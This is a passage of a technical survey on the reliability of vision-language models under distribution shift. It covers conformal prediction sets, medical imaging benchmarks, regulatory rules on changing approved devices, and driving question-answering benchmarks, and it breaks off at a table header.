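Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one hospital's patients satisfy this. With 99 calibration cases, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and when it is, the prediction set contains the true label. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will be large.

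The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new patients. With only 99 calibration cases, the coverage (the share of new cases whose set contains the true label) will usually be between about 83% and 95% for any one sample. A collapsed lung isn't on the list, so no set can contain it, and the guarantee doesn't apply to patients who have one.

### Set sizes for zero-shot CLIP

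The guarantee only requires the calibration and test cases to match each other, so it holds even though CLIP's training data differ from almost any hospital's images. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) confirmed this on 15 datasets, using half of each test set for calibration. With a ViT-B/16 encoder and α = 0.1, coverage was almost exactly 90%. The sets contained 5.5 labels on average with the score 1 − p and 9.9 with APS, another common score, which adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the one being scored.

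Large prediction sets may be of little use, so a developer might want to make CLIP more accurate by tuning it on the calibration labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that this breaks exchangeability between the calibration cases and new ones. The tuned model does better on the calibration cases, so the threshold is too strict and the sets for new cases miss the true label too often.

Their alternative, Conf-OT, adjusts the class probabilities of the calibration and test images together. It repeatedly rescales them until each class's share of the total matches its frequency among the calibration labels and every image counts equally. This reduced the average set from 5.5 labels to 4.4 with the score 1 − p, and from 9.9 to 7.6 with APS, while coverage stayed at 90%. Most of the gain with 1 − p depends on knowing the class frequencies, since assuming equal frequencies gave 5.3 labels.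 Conf-OT also needs a batch of test images, though batches of 8 or 16 still worked. As with the online methods, an image's result can depend on the other images in the batch.

### When average coverage hides the worst classes

Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same kind of images. Sharma and Dutta's *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (August 2026) examined what happens when the images change after calibration. They calibrated CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the APS sets on shifted images.

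| Test images | CLIP coverage (%) | OpenCLIP coverage (%) | SigLIP coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

These averages look fairly good except on ImageNet-A, but on sketches, 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and some had zero coverage. With 50 sketches per class, chance alone would almost never push a properly covered class below 70%. The average stayed high because the sets contained the true label 97–99% of the time when the model's first choice was right. When it was wrong, they contained the true label only 65–75% of the time, so classes that the model usually gets wrong had low coverage.

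A developer couldn't have identified these classes beforehand, because a class's coverage on sketches was hardly related to its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs (correlations of 0.06 to 0.19). It was closely related only to the class's accuracy on sketches (about 0.7). Larger models didn't solve the problem. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of sketches correctly but still left 11% of classes below 70% coverage.

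Even without a shift, the coverage guarantee for prediction sets holds only on average. On photographs of 196 kinds of car, CLIP's prediction sets included the correct class for 90% of images overall, but for only 18% of images in the worst class.

Sharma and Dutta tried several corrections. One sets a separate threshold for each class, and another sets one for each group of similar classes. The table gives results for CLIP on sketches.

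| Method | Labels used for calibration | Average coverage (%) | Worst class (%) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | photographs | 86.2 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Threshold per class | photographs | 87.3 | 0 | 45.3 |
| Threshold per group | photographs | 83.0 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | photographs, plus unlabelled sketches | 89.8 | 0 | 27.9 |
| One threshold, 99.9% target | photographs | 99.8 | 31 | 453.4 |
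| Threshold per class | sketches | 91.1 | 75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT nearly restored average coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class. Per-class thresholds failed because the thresholds learned from photographs were almost unrelated to the ones needed for sketches. Using the model's own predictions on sketches as labels made coverage worse, lowering the average to 61–71%, probably because those labels are wrong for exactly the classes whose coverage needs to improve.

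Only labelled sketches substantially improved coverage for the worst class. Sharma and Dutta point out that its coverage, at 75%, is still below the target. But even if all 1,000 classes truly met the target, the worst would measure about 74% by chance with 50 test images per class, so the remaining shortfall may be due to chance.

Calibrating each class separately takes many labels, though. With five per class, the required rank is ⌈6 × 0.9⌉ = 6, but there are only five scores, so the method has to return all 1,000 classes. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, coverage of the worst class was still only 50–55%. A hospital choosing among three diagnoses needs far fewer labels in total, and could reasonably calibrate each diagnosis separately.

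If the developer only needs average coverage to hold, labels from a harder dataset may be enough. Thresholds calibrated on sketches gave 91–92% coverage on ImageNetV2, while those calibrated on ImageNetV2 gave 88–89% on sketches. The developer would need to know in advance which dataset is harder.

The choice of score also matters more under shift. Across four shifted sets and the three model families, the score 1 − p gave sets averaging only 2.0 classes, but coverage fell to 70%, compared with 84% for APS. APS needs probabilities that sum to one, but SigLIP scores each class separately. Applying APS directly to SigLIP's scores gave sets of 568 classes on ordinary photographs. Converting the scores with a softmax first reduced the sets to 5 classes.

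### Answering only the easier cases

Selective prediction means answering some inputs and passing the rest to a person, as in the wildlife survey that accepted only labels with at least 95% confidence. Another rule is to answer only when the prediction set is small. When Sharma and Dutta accepted only sketches whose sets had at most five labels, they kept 47% of all sketches with CLIP, at 88% coverage, and 74% with SigLIP, at 90% coverage.

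Set size was no better than ordinary confidence for choosing which images to answer. The conformal guarantee also doesn't apply to the answered images, because selecting them changes the population. The rule needs no labels from the new site, but the 88% and 90% were measured on sketches, and a developer would need labelled images to check the figure elsewhere. The rule also refuses many images from the hard classes, so someone who mostly meets those classes gets little help.

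### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A site may have thousands of images but no labels to check coverage or accuracy. Agreement between two models still gives an upper limit on their average accuracy. If they agree on 70% of images, their average accuracy can't be above 85%, because at most one of them is right on each of the other images. Agreement gives no lower limit, since both models can give the same wrong answer.

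*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) cites several methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, including one from *Predicting the performance of foundation models via agreement-on-the-line* (2024). The idea builds on the accuracy line, which relates accuracy under shift to reference accuracy. If agreement between pairs of models follows the same line, a developer can fit the line without labels from the new site and use it to predict accuracy there. If the agreement rates gave the line from the earlier example, a model with 76% reference accuracy should score about 54% at the new site.

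The developer has to run several models on the new images, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the two lines coincide. This assumption could fail if the models share misleading cues. For example, if most of them recognise polar bears by the snow, they may give the same wrong answer for a bear on dirt, and agreement will stay high while accuracy falls.

### Ranking models by the cues they use

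Mohammad and Younis's own method, published in October 2026, addresses this problem for generative models that answer yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It doesn't run the candidate models on the new images at all. Each model gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

```
score = source error + Σ_j (reliance on cue j) × (share of questions where cue j misleads)
```

Source error is the model's error rate on 200 labelled questions. To measure reliance on the scene, the researchers erase an object from each of 100 labelled images, leave the objects that usually appear with it, and ask the model whether the erased object is there. They subtract the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, so that a general tendency to answer yes doesn't count as reliance.

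In an invented example, model A has a source error of 5% and a reliance of 0.40, while model B has a source error of 11% and a reliance of 0.10. If the scene is misleading for 10% of the new site's questions, the scores are 9% for A and 12% for B, so A is better. If it is misleading for 80%, the scores are 37% and 19%, so B is better.

A separate detector estimates that share from the site's unlabelled images. Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers measure its error rates on 650 to 1,200 labelled questions and correct for them:

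```
share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)
```

If a detector flags 80% of misleading questions, 10% of the others and 60% of questions overall, the corrected estimate of the share that are misleading is (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 71%.

The table shows how many percentage points worse the chosen model was than the best of 21 candidates. In the last three columns, the scene is misleading for about 80% of the questions.

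| How the model was chosen | Random objects | COCO | OpenImages | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest source error | 1.6 | 2.3 | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| At random | 4.3 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| Highest average confidence | 1.9 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Best of nine label-free estimators | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Cue-based score | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

On OpenImages and Objects365, choosing by source error was worse than choosing at random, while the cue-based score came within a point of the best model. None of the nine other estimators, which include agreement between models, came closer than 11.6 points on OpenImages and 5.1 on Objects365. A test on new images, with the method's choices fixed in advance, gave similar results. The chosen model's error was 18.8%, compared with 30.4% when choosing by source error. On COCO, the method did no better than source error, contrary to the researchers'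 prediction.

Confidence was unreliable because misled models stayed confident. Their average confidence was 0.86 when text pasted onto an image denied that a visible object was there, compared with 0.94 on clean images. Choosing a model by the cue-based score worked well in this test but missed the best model when the misleading words were on real stickers.

The method can account only for cues that someone has thought to measure and can detect at the new site. It ranks models but doesn't reliably estimate their accuracy. On COCO, its scores were several times higher than the error rates, so a developer wouldn't know whether the best candidate was good enough to use. If the 650 labelled questions were a random sample from the new site, the developer could use them to measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 3 points.

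## Medical imaging

When a model developed at one hospital is used at another, several kinds of distribution shift usually occur at once. Testing the model on labelled images from the second hospital would show how well it performs there, but many published evaluations of medical models use training and test images from the same source.

### What differs between hospitals

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) lists differences in equipment, imaging protocol, patients, disease frequency and annotation as sources of clinical shift. Each type of imaging also has its own artefacts. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates streaks from metal implants in CT, uneven brightness in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and colour variation in stained tissue.

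Disease frequency can differ greatly between datasets. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared X-rays from a US intensive-care population, US outpatients and a Spanish hospital. Six findings, such as fluid around the lungs, had frequencies of 19–97% in the intensive-care dataset but below 10% in the other two. Annotation explains part of this gap. The software that labelled the intensive-care reports often labelled findings as uncertain or unmentioned, and the researchers scored only definite labels, which probably excluded many patients without the finding.

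Web data cover little of this variation. Hospitals keep most scans private, and the medical pictures that do reach the web are often figures from articles. The raw data can also be quite different from photographs. A CT scan, for example, records how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units, and *DINO-MX* (2025) shows that these values are distributed very differently from the colour values of natural images.

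Training on medical images from several centres doesn't guarantee that a model will work well on images from elsewhere. *DINO-MX* describes a COVID-19 model developed on 1,286 CT scans from multiple centres. On external scans, it still outlined the lungs with an overlap score of 0.97 out of 1, but it became significantly worse at marking infected areas and recognising the disease.

### Three kinds of model on the same X-rays

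*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) compared five models at detecting tuberculosis. Four were contrastive models that classified zero-shot: OpenCLIP, trained on web images; BioMedCLIP, on figures from biomedical articles; MedSigLIP, on images from several medical specialties; and CheXficient, on chest X-rays. The fifth, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, was trained specifically for the task on 5,280 X-rays from the TBX11K dataset.

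The table gives AUROC for telling images with tuberculosis from those without, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | TBX11K validation | Montgomery | Shenzhen | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (five networks averaged) | 0.999 | 0.629 | 0.629 | not tested |
| OpenCLIP | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.623 | 0.528 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.742 | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.713 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.800 | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
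| CheXficient | 0.795 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.878 |

The ResNet-50 was almost perfect on images from its own source, but on the two outside datasets it was little better than OpenCLIP and far worse than all three medical models. CheXficient's training data included VinDr-CXR, so its result on that dataset isn't an outside test. The other models' training data may also have included some of these images, since all four datasets are older than the models.

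Near-duplicate images didn't explain the ResNet's failure. After Akhtar and colleagues removed every suspected duplicate and retrained the ResNet, it scored 0.733 on Shenzhen and 0.678 on Montgomery. It may have learned cues specific to TBX11K, but the researchers didn't identify any.

This result comes from one training procedure with only 480 tuberculosis images, so it doesn't show that task-specific networks always transfer badly. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained networks on 153,255 X-rays from one hospital to recognise seven labels. In the best case, AUROC fell from 0.793 internally to 0.783 on an outside dataset. That network started from the weights of DINOv3, the encoder trained on images alone, so a developer with many labelled X-rays may not need a vision-language model to build a classifier that transfers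 well.

Medical pretraining doesn't always beat general pretraining. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), DINOv3 outperformed BioMedCLIP on one chest X-ray dataset and came close on another, but fell well behind specialised pathology models on tissue slides. Among generative models, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* that large general models matched or beat medical ones on several question-answering benchmarks, but considered none of the models reliable enough for clinical use.

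### Healthy controls make the task easier

The Montgomery and Shenzhen datasets contain only normal X-rays and X-rays from tuberculosis patients. Clinicians also have to distinguish tuberculosis from other lung diseases, so Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images and changed the comparison images.

| Model | TBX11K: healthy | TBX11K: other illness | VinDr-CXR: no finding | VinDr-CXR: pneumonia | VinDr-CXR: lung tumour |
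|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.550 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.780 | 0.334 | 0.306 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.918 | 0.331 | 0.380 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.372 |

MedSigLIP's 0.331 means that a pneumonia image received a higher tuberculosis score than a tuberculosis image about two times in three. The medical models may partly be detecting that something is wrong with the lungs. Their advantage over the ResNet-50 on outside data is therefore in telling tuberculosis from normal lungs, which is little evidence of how well they would detect tuberculosis among clinic patients who have a cough.

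Prompt wording also affects performance. CheXficient's AUROC on TBX11K was 0.835 with text written like a radiology report, but 0.622 with sentences saying that tuberculosis "is present" or "is absent".

### Thresholds that don't transfer

A screening programme needs a threshold score above which it sends a patient for further tests. For each zero-shot model, Akhtar and colleagues chose a threshold that caught 95% of the tuberculosis cases in TBX11K's training images, then applied it to four other sets of images. The thresholds still caught at least 95% of cases in only four of the 16 combinations of model and image set.

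That count makes the thresholds look worse than they are. Even if a threshold's true detection rate stayed at 95%, the measured rate would fall below 95% about half the time by chance. On TBX11K's own validation images, three models detected 92–94% of 200 cases, a shortfall that could easily be due to chance.

False alarms are a bigger problem. MedSigLIP's threshold correctly ruled out tuberculosis in 94% of people without it in Montgomery, but only 42% in VinDr-CXR. CheXficient's threshold detected 98% of the tuberculosis cases in VinDr-CXR, but it also flagged 209 of 210 pneumonia patients and all 73 patients with lung tumours. OpenCLIP passed the 95% test twice because it flagged nearly everyone.

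Using local labels to choose a new decision threshold can improve a model's classifications. *Does Bigger Mean Better?* (2025) reports that this put zero-shot BioMedCLIP ahead of a small task-specific network at detecting pneumonia, and close to such a network at detecting tuberculosis. But changing the threshold doesn't change the model's ranking, so it can't correct one that places pneumonia above tuberculosis.

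### Generative models that find nothing

A generative model may give only a yes-or-no answer, with no score to threshold. Yu and colleagues tested MedGemma, LLaVA-Med and the chest X-ray specialist CheXagent on their three datasets. When asked to report on all six findings, MedGemma labeled every finding absent in all 21,862 of its scored judgments on the Spanish images. This gave high accuracy because each finding was rare, but it missed every patient who had one.

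LLaVA-Med labelled every finding absent in all three datasets. When asked about each finding separately, it labelled every one present. The output therefore carried no information about the patient in either format. The cause could be the model, the prompt or the software that parses the answers.

CheXagent missed 8–44% of positive cases in the intensive-care dataset, depending on the finding. In the Spanish dataset, it missed every positive case for five findings and 89% for the sixth. Its internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" still separated positive from negative Spanish cases better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.69. Some of the failure may therefore come from the model's threshold for answering "yes", which a hospital can't adjust if it sees only the final answer.

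A hospital in this position can still measure how often the verdicts agree with its own labels. One method that Yu and colleagues tested combines a few local labels with results from other hospitals, separately for each finding and for "present" and "absent" verdicts:

```
estimated agreement = (y + α) / (n + α + β)
```

Here, y is the number of correct local verdicts out of n, and α and β summarise the other hospitals' results. In a hypothetical example, those results indicate 90% agreement and are given the same weight as two local cases, so α = 1.8 and β = 0.2. If six of ten local verdicts are correct, the estimate is (1.8 + 6)/(2 + 10), or 65%.

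For MedGemma in the intensive-care dataset, the average gap between estimated and actual agreement was 0.078 with 200 local labels, compared with 0.366 when using one overall rate based mostly on the other hospitals. However, the method's 95% uncertainty ranges were too narrow. They contained the later result 87% of the time, and only 78% of the time in the intensive-care dataset.

The reference labels are also imperfect. A researcher who reread 150 of the studies agreed only moderately with the labels (Cohen's κ of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the models' apparent errors may be labelling errors.

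### RobustMedCLIP and tuning on clean images

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a little fine-tuning makes contrastive models more robust to corrupted images. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, covers microscope images of blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and cross-sectional retinal scans (OCT). It applies seven corruptions to these images at five severities: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, brightness changes, contrast changes and pixelation. They also used MedMNIST-C, an existing benchmark of lower-resolution images.

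Their model, RobustMedCLIP, adds low-rank adapters to BioMedCLIP's image encoder. They trained the adapters on up to 10% of the clean training images and no corrupted ones. The table gives error rates as a percentage of those of OpenAI's CLIP, so lower is better and 100 means the same error rate as CLIP.

| Image type | Clean MediMeta: before → after tuning | MediMeta-C: before → after | MedMNIST-C: before → after |
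|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 111 → 24 | 112 → 70 | 90 → 51 |
| Breast | 90 → 67 | 89 → 68 | 68 → 79 |
| Chest X-ray | 100 → 63 | 98 → 78 | 115 → 61 |
| Retina photographs | 364 → 95 | 372 → 134 | 122 → 134 |
| Retina OCT | 105 → 43 | 104 → 69 | 98 → 67 |

Tuning lowered the error on corrupted images in eight of the ten tests. Before tuning, BioMedCLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in five of them, so medical pretraining alone did not consistently protect against corruption.

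Much of the gain that Imam and colleagues describe as robustness is ordinary accuracy. On blood cells, tuning cut the error to 24% of CLIP's on clean images, but only to 70% on corrupted ones. If CLIP misclassified 80% of the images in both cases (an invented figure), the tuned model would misclassify 19% of clean images and 56% of corrupted ones. It would be more accurate than CLIP on both, but corruption would lower its accuracy by 37 points and leave CLIP's unchanged.

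The tuning images also came from the same datasets as the test images, so the results show that a few labelled local images are valuable, but not how the tuned model would perform at another hospital. Imam and colleagues suggest that the variety of image types matters more than the number of images. Their test with 1% to 10% of the training images varied only the number, so it doesn't show which matters more.

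### Does fine-tuning cost robustness?

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui and colleagues tested a wider range of image damage and reached a less favourable conclusion about fine-tuning. They used 40 types of damage, 28 of which imitate artefacts of particular kinds of medical imaging, and set the severity by how similar the damaged image remained to the original.

When MedGemma answered questions about medical images zero-shot, corrupting the images lowered its accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned it with low-rank adapters to draw boxes around findings. On this task, corruption lowered its accuracy from 65.4% to 22.3%, and that of the newer MedGemma 1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0%. They infer that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but reduces robustness.

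The tasks are too different to support this. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together, so a small shift can make a correct box wrong. A question may be answerable from its wording or from a rough impression of the image. The image corruptions also include rotation and translation, which move the finding, so a correct box would count as wrong if the true box wasn't moved to match. The untuned general models don't provide a useful comparison, because they scored only 0–10% at drawing boxes and had almost no accuracy to lose.

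Gemini 2.5 Flash was a large exception among the zero-shot results. It answered the most questions correctly on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on damaged ones, or 54% of its accuracy. The remaining 31% is close to guessing if the questions have four options, so refusals or unreadable replies might explain some of the loss. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points.

Comparisons within a single task give better evidence. Cui and colleagues tuned two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways and measured the overlap between predicted and true outlines. Averaged over both models, damage to the images reduced this overlap by 0.025 after full fine-tuning and by 0.048 with low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and the adapters change only a few, so this result is the opposite of what one would expect if robustness came simply from leaving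 the pretrained model alone.

Most of that difference came from SAM-Med2D. Under general corruptions such as noise and blur, its overlap fell by 0.019 with full fine-tuning and 0.051 with adapters, while MedSAM's fell by 0.021 and 0.025. The adapter versions were also the least accurate on clean images in every dataset, so they may have been poorly trained. This experiment has no untuned version either. RobustMedCLIP compares performance on the same task before and after tuning, and there tuning usually helped.

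The evidence therefore shows that a fine-tuned medical model can fail badly on damaged images, but not that fine-tuning in general makes medical models less robust. Developers should test for such failures on the task the model will perform.

### Prediction sets for diagnoses

Conformal prediction often returns large sets of possible labels for zero-shot medical models, because these models are inaccurate. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an average zero-shot accuracy of 50.2% on nine tasks, even with models specialised for tissue slides, retinas or chest X-rays. Tuning on 16 labelled images per class raised the average to 67.4%.

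Using the same images to tune the model and calibrate the sets would break the coverage guarantee. The researchers avoid this by treating the new image as a training image too:

1. Assume that the new image has the first possible diagnosis, and add it to the labelled images.
2. Fit a classifier to all of them, including the new one.
3. Keep the diagnosis if the new image fits it about as well as the labelled images fit theirs.
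4. Repeat for every other diagnosis.

When the assumed diagnosis is the true one, the new image and the labelled ones have had the same treatment, so their scores are comparable. The classifier has to be very fast, because the procedure fits it once per diagnosis for every patient. Theirs needs no gradual training and computes each class vector directly:

```
class vector = text vector + sum of the image vectors labelled with that class
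```

With 16 classes, this takes about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.8 seconds for ordinary training. The method's prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than those from calibrating the zero-shot model, and average coverage was at the chosen level.

Coverage still missed the target on some datasets. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the test patients differ from the calibration patients, and that the labelled images were balanced across classes while the test images were not. Both mismatches could be worse at a new hospital.

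Akhtar and Tanveer calibrated sets of possible diagnoses on one dataset of skin images, HAM10000, and tested them on two others. With BioMedCLIP and an existing method that adapts its threshold to similar images, the sets contained the true diagnosis for 96.4% of patients in the ISIC 2019 dataset, but for only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. The class with the lowest coverage wasn't always the rarest in the calibration data, and it changed with the model.

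CALCoDe first finds diagnoses with low coverage on validation images, then uses separate calibration images to set a looser threshold for each of them. It refers images unlike the reference data to a person. The method raised coverage of actinic keratosis to 97.0%. Coverage of the worst class was at least 95% with each of four models on both outside datasets.

It reached this level by returning nearly every label. On ISIC 2019, the average set contained 6.71 of the seven diagnoses, and the method referred 13% of images to a person. On the other dataset, which contains ordinary clinical photographs instead of magnified skin images, the average set contained 4.99 of five diagnoses, and the method referred 32% of images. A system that always returned every diagnosis would have perfect coverage and be useless. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge this and conclude that calibration can't separate diagnoses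 that the model's features don't distinguish, which means that a hospital in that situation needs a better model.

### Rules on changing an approved device

Retuning a model or changing its threshold may help it work better at a new hospital, but it can also turn an approved device into one that regulators haven't reviewed. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

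If the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan with a device, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without another review. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides for these plans, and the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software sets out their three parts. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ between sites, but the device has to keep its intended use.

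Setting a threshold for each hospital from a fixed number of local labels would suit such a plan, because the manufacturer could specify the procedure and the minimum accuracy in advance. Online test-time adaptation would be harder to include, because nobody can check each new version before using it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to planned changes. Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. As adopted, the Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and their instructions must state their accuracy. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must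 reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Adaptation methods that learn from their own predictions carry a similar risk.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and existing device law applies in the meantime. Once the duties start, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on the provider's legal duties.

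## Driving and robot control

A car or a robot arm may have to act within a fraction of a second, while a doctor usually has time to check a model's diagnosis. The harm a wrong answer causes depends on the model's role in the system and whether anything checks its output.

### What an error costs in each role

Labelling is the role least directly involved in controlling the vehicle. Developers need to find unusual scenes in huge collections of recordings, and Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* that captioning these recordings by hand is slow. *Impromptu VLA* (2025) used a model to sort descriptions of driving scenes into conventional and unconventional ones, after adjusting the prompt until the model largely agreed with two people on about 1,000 descriptions. A labelling error doesn't directly move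 a vehicle, and people can catch some errors by checking a sample, but an unusual scene that the model misses may never reach the training data.

A model can also describe the scene to a passenger, an engineer or another part of the system. If the description only explains a decision that other software has made, an error misleads people but doesn't change how the car drives. An error is more dangerous if a driver-assistance system uses the description to decide when to warn the driver.

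In planning, the model chooses a manoeuvre, such as slowing down, and conventional software carries it out. That software can reject a plan that would hit an object the sensors have detected. Planning needs accurate distances and directions. According to *ScenePilot-4K* (2026), general pretraining carries over well to coarse scene description but doesn't reliably provide this geometric information, so a model that describes a street well may still plan badly.

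In direct control, a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movements, and each mistake changes what the camera sees next. If, for example, each of 100 independent decisions had a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error would be about 63%.

*Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that most evaluations of driving models are open-loop, meaning that the model's answers don't affect what it sees next. All the driving results below are open-loop, so they show how often models answer wrongly but not whether a vehicle would recover.

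### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' answers about driving depend on the camera images. Its benchmark, DriveBench, takes 200 moments from DriveLM, a set of questions about real recordings from six cameras on a car. Each image appears once undamaged and once with each of 15 kinds of artificial damage, which gives 19,200 frames. The damage imitates bad weather and lighting, dirt or water on the lens, sensor failures, motion blur and transmission errors. In a 17th setting, the images are black, so the model can use only the text of the question.

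Of the 20,498 questions, 1,261 are ordinary driving questions about perception, prediction, planning and the car's behaviour. The other 19,237 ask about the damage or mention it in a driving question. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, graded the answers from 0 to 100 for correctness and quality of explanation. The table shows seven of the 12 models. The perception questions had three options, so random guessing would score about 33%.

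| Model | Perception, clean images (%) | Perception, no image (%) | Planning score, clean | Planning score, damaged | Planning score, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 54.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 46.3 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 46.9 |
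| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 45.3 | 44.4 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 38.9 |

GPT-4o kept 97% of its planning score without visual input. When asked which actions could cause a collision, it mentioned sudden acceleration and lane changes. The grader gave this answer 87 points, although it would apply to almost any road.

Damaging the images hardly changed most models' scores, but people's score on behaviour questions fell from 70 to 54. The models may therefore have appeared robust only because they weren't using much of the image.

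Xie and colleagues' results without images are more mixed than their claim that scores stay close to normal across tasks and models. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B fell well below chance on perception, and Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score dropped from 49 to 6. These models may often have declined to answer, which would be the right response to a black image.

When the question named the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds, by up to 14 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 20 points on average. Some replies were that the image didn't allow an answer, which the scoring counts as an error but which could be the safest output in a vehicle. The models rarely gave such warnings when the question didn't mention the damage.

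Training on driving data didn't solve these problems. Dolphins, a driving model trained mainly on another set of recordings, scored only 10 on perception and 9 on behaviour on clean images. DriveLM's own model did well on measures that compare wording with the reference answer, but less well when GPT-3.5 graded its answers. Xie and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned the expected style of answer.

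### How a skewed answer key hides guessing

In the original DriveLM data, "going straight" is the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

```
accuracy = Σ_k (share of questions with answer k) × (accuracy on those questions)
```

A model that always answers "going straight" scores 78.6%, the share of questions with that answer, without using the image. A model that uses the image and is right on 75% of the questions for each answer scores only 75%. The constant answer also scores the same in fog or with black images, so it appears perfectly robust. Giving each of the four possible answers equal weight would lower the constant answer's score to 25% and leave the other model's at 75%.

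Xie and colleagues therefore chose a more balanced sample for DriveBench. On its behaviour questions, the seven models in the table scored only 23–37% with clean images. Guessing would give 25%, and people scored 69.5%. Removing the images couldn't lower the models' scores much, so they mainly show that the models couldn't do the task.

The perception questions may still be unbalanced. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" however the images were damaged, and the 13B version scored exactly 50% both with and without images. If it gave that answer to every perception question, "going ahead" is still correct for half of them, and GPT-4o's 59% is only 9 points better than always answering "going ahead". The questions also state which camera shows the object and where the object appears, and Qwen2-VL-7B seems to have used these clues to guess how the object was moving.

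### Glare, fog and confidence

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer models of up to about 10 billion parameters. They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to the images in four sets of driving questions. On questions from French driving-theory tests, accuracy changed by about 2 points at most. Without a test on black images, it is unclear whether the models coped with the damage or answered from general knowledge.

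The results on NuScenes-QA-mini, which asks about particular objects, are more informative. The AUROC here evaluates an uncertainty score that combines the entropy of the model's predictions with how much the important parts of the image affected the answer.

| Model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, fog (%) | Accuracy, glare (%) | AUROC, clean → glare | ECE, clean → glare |
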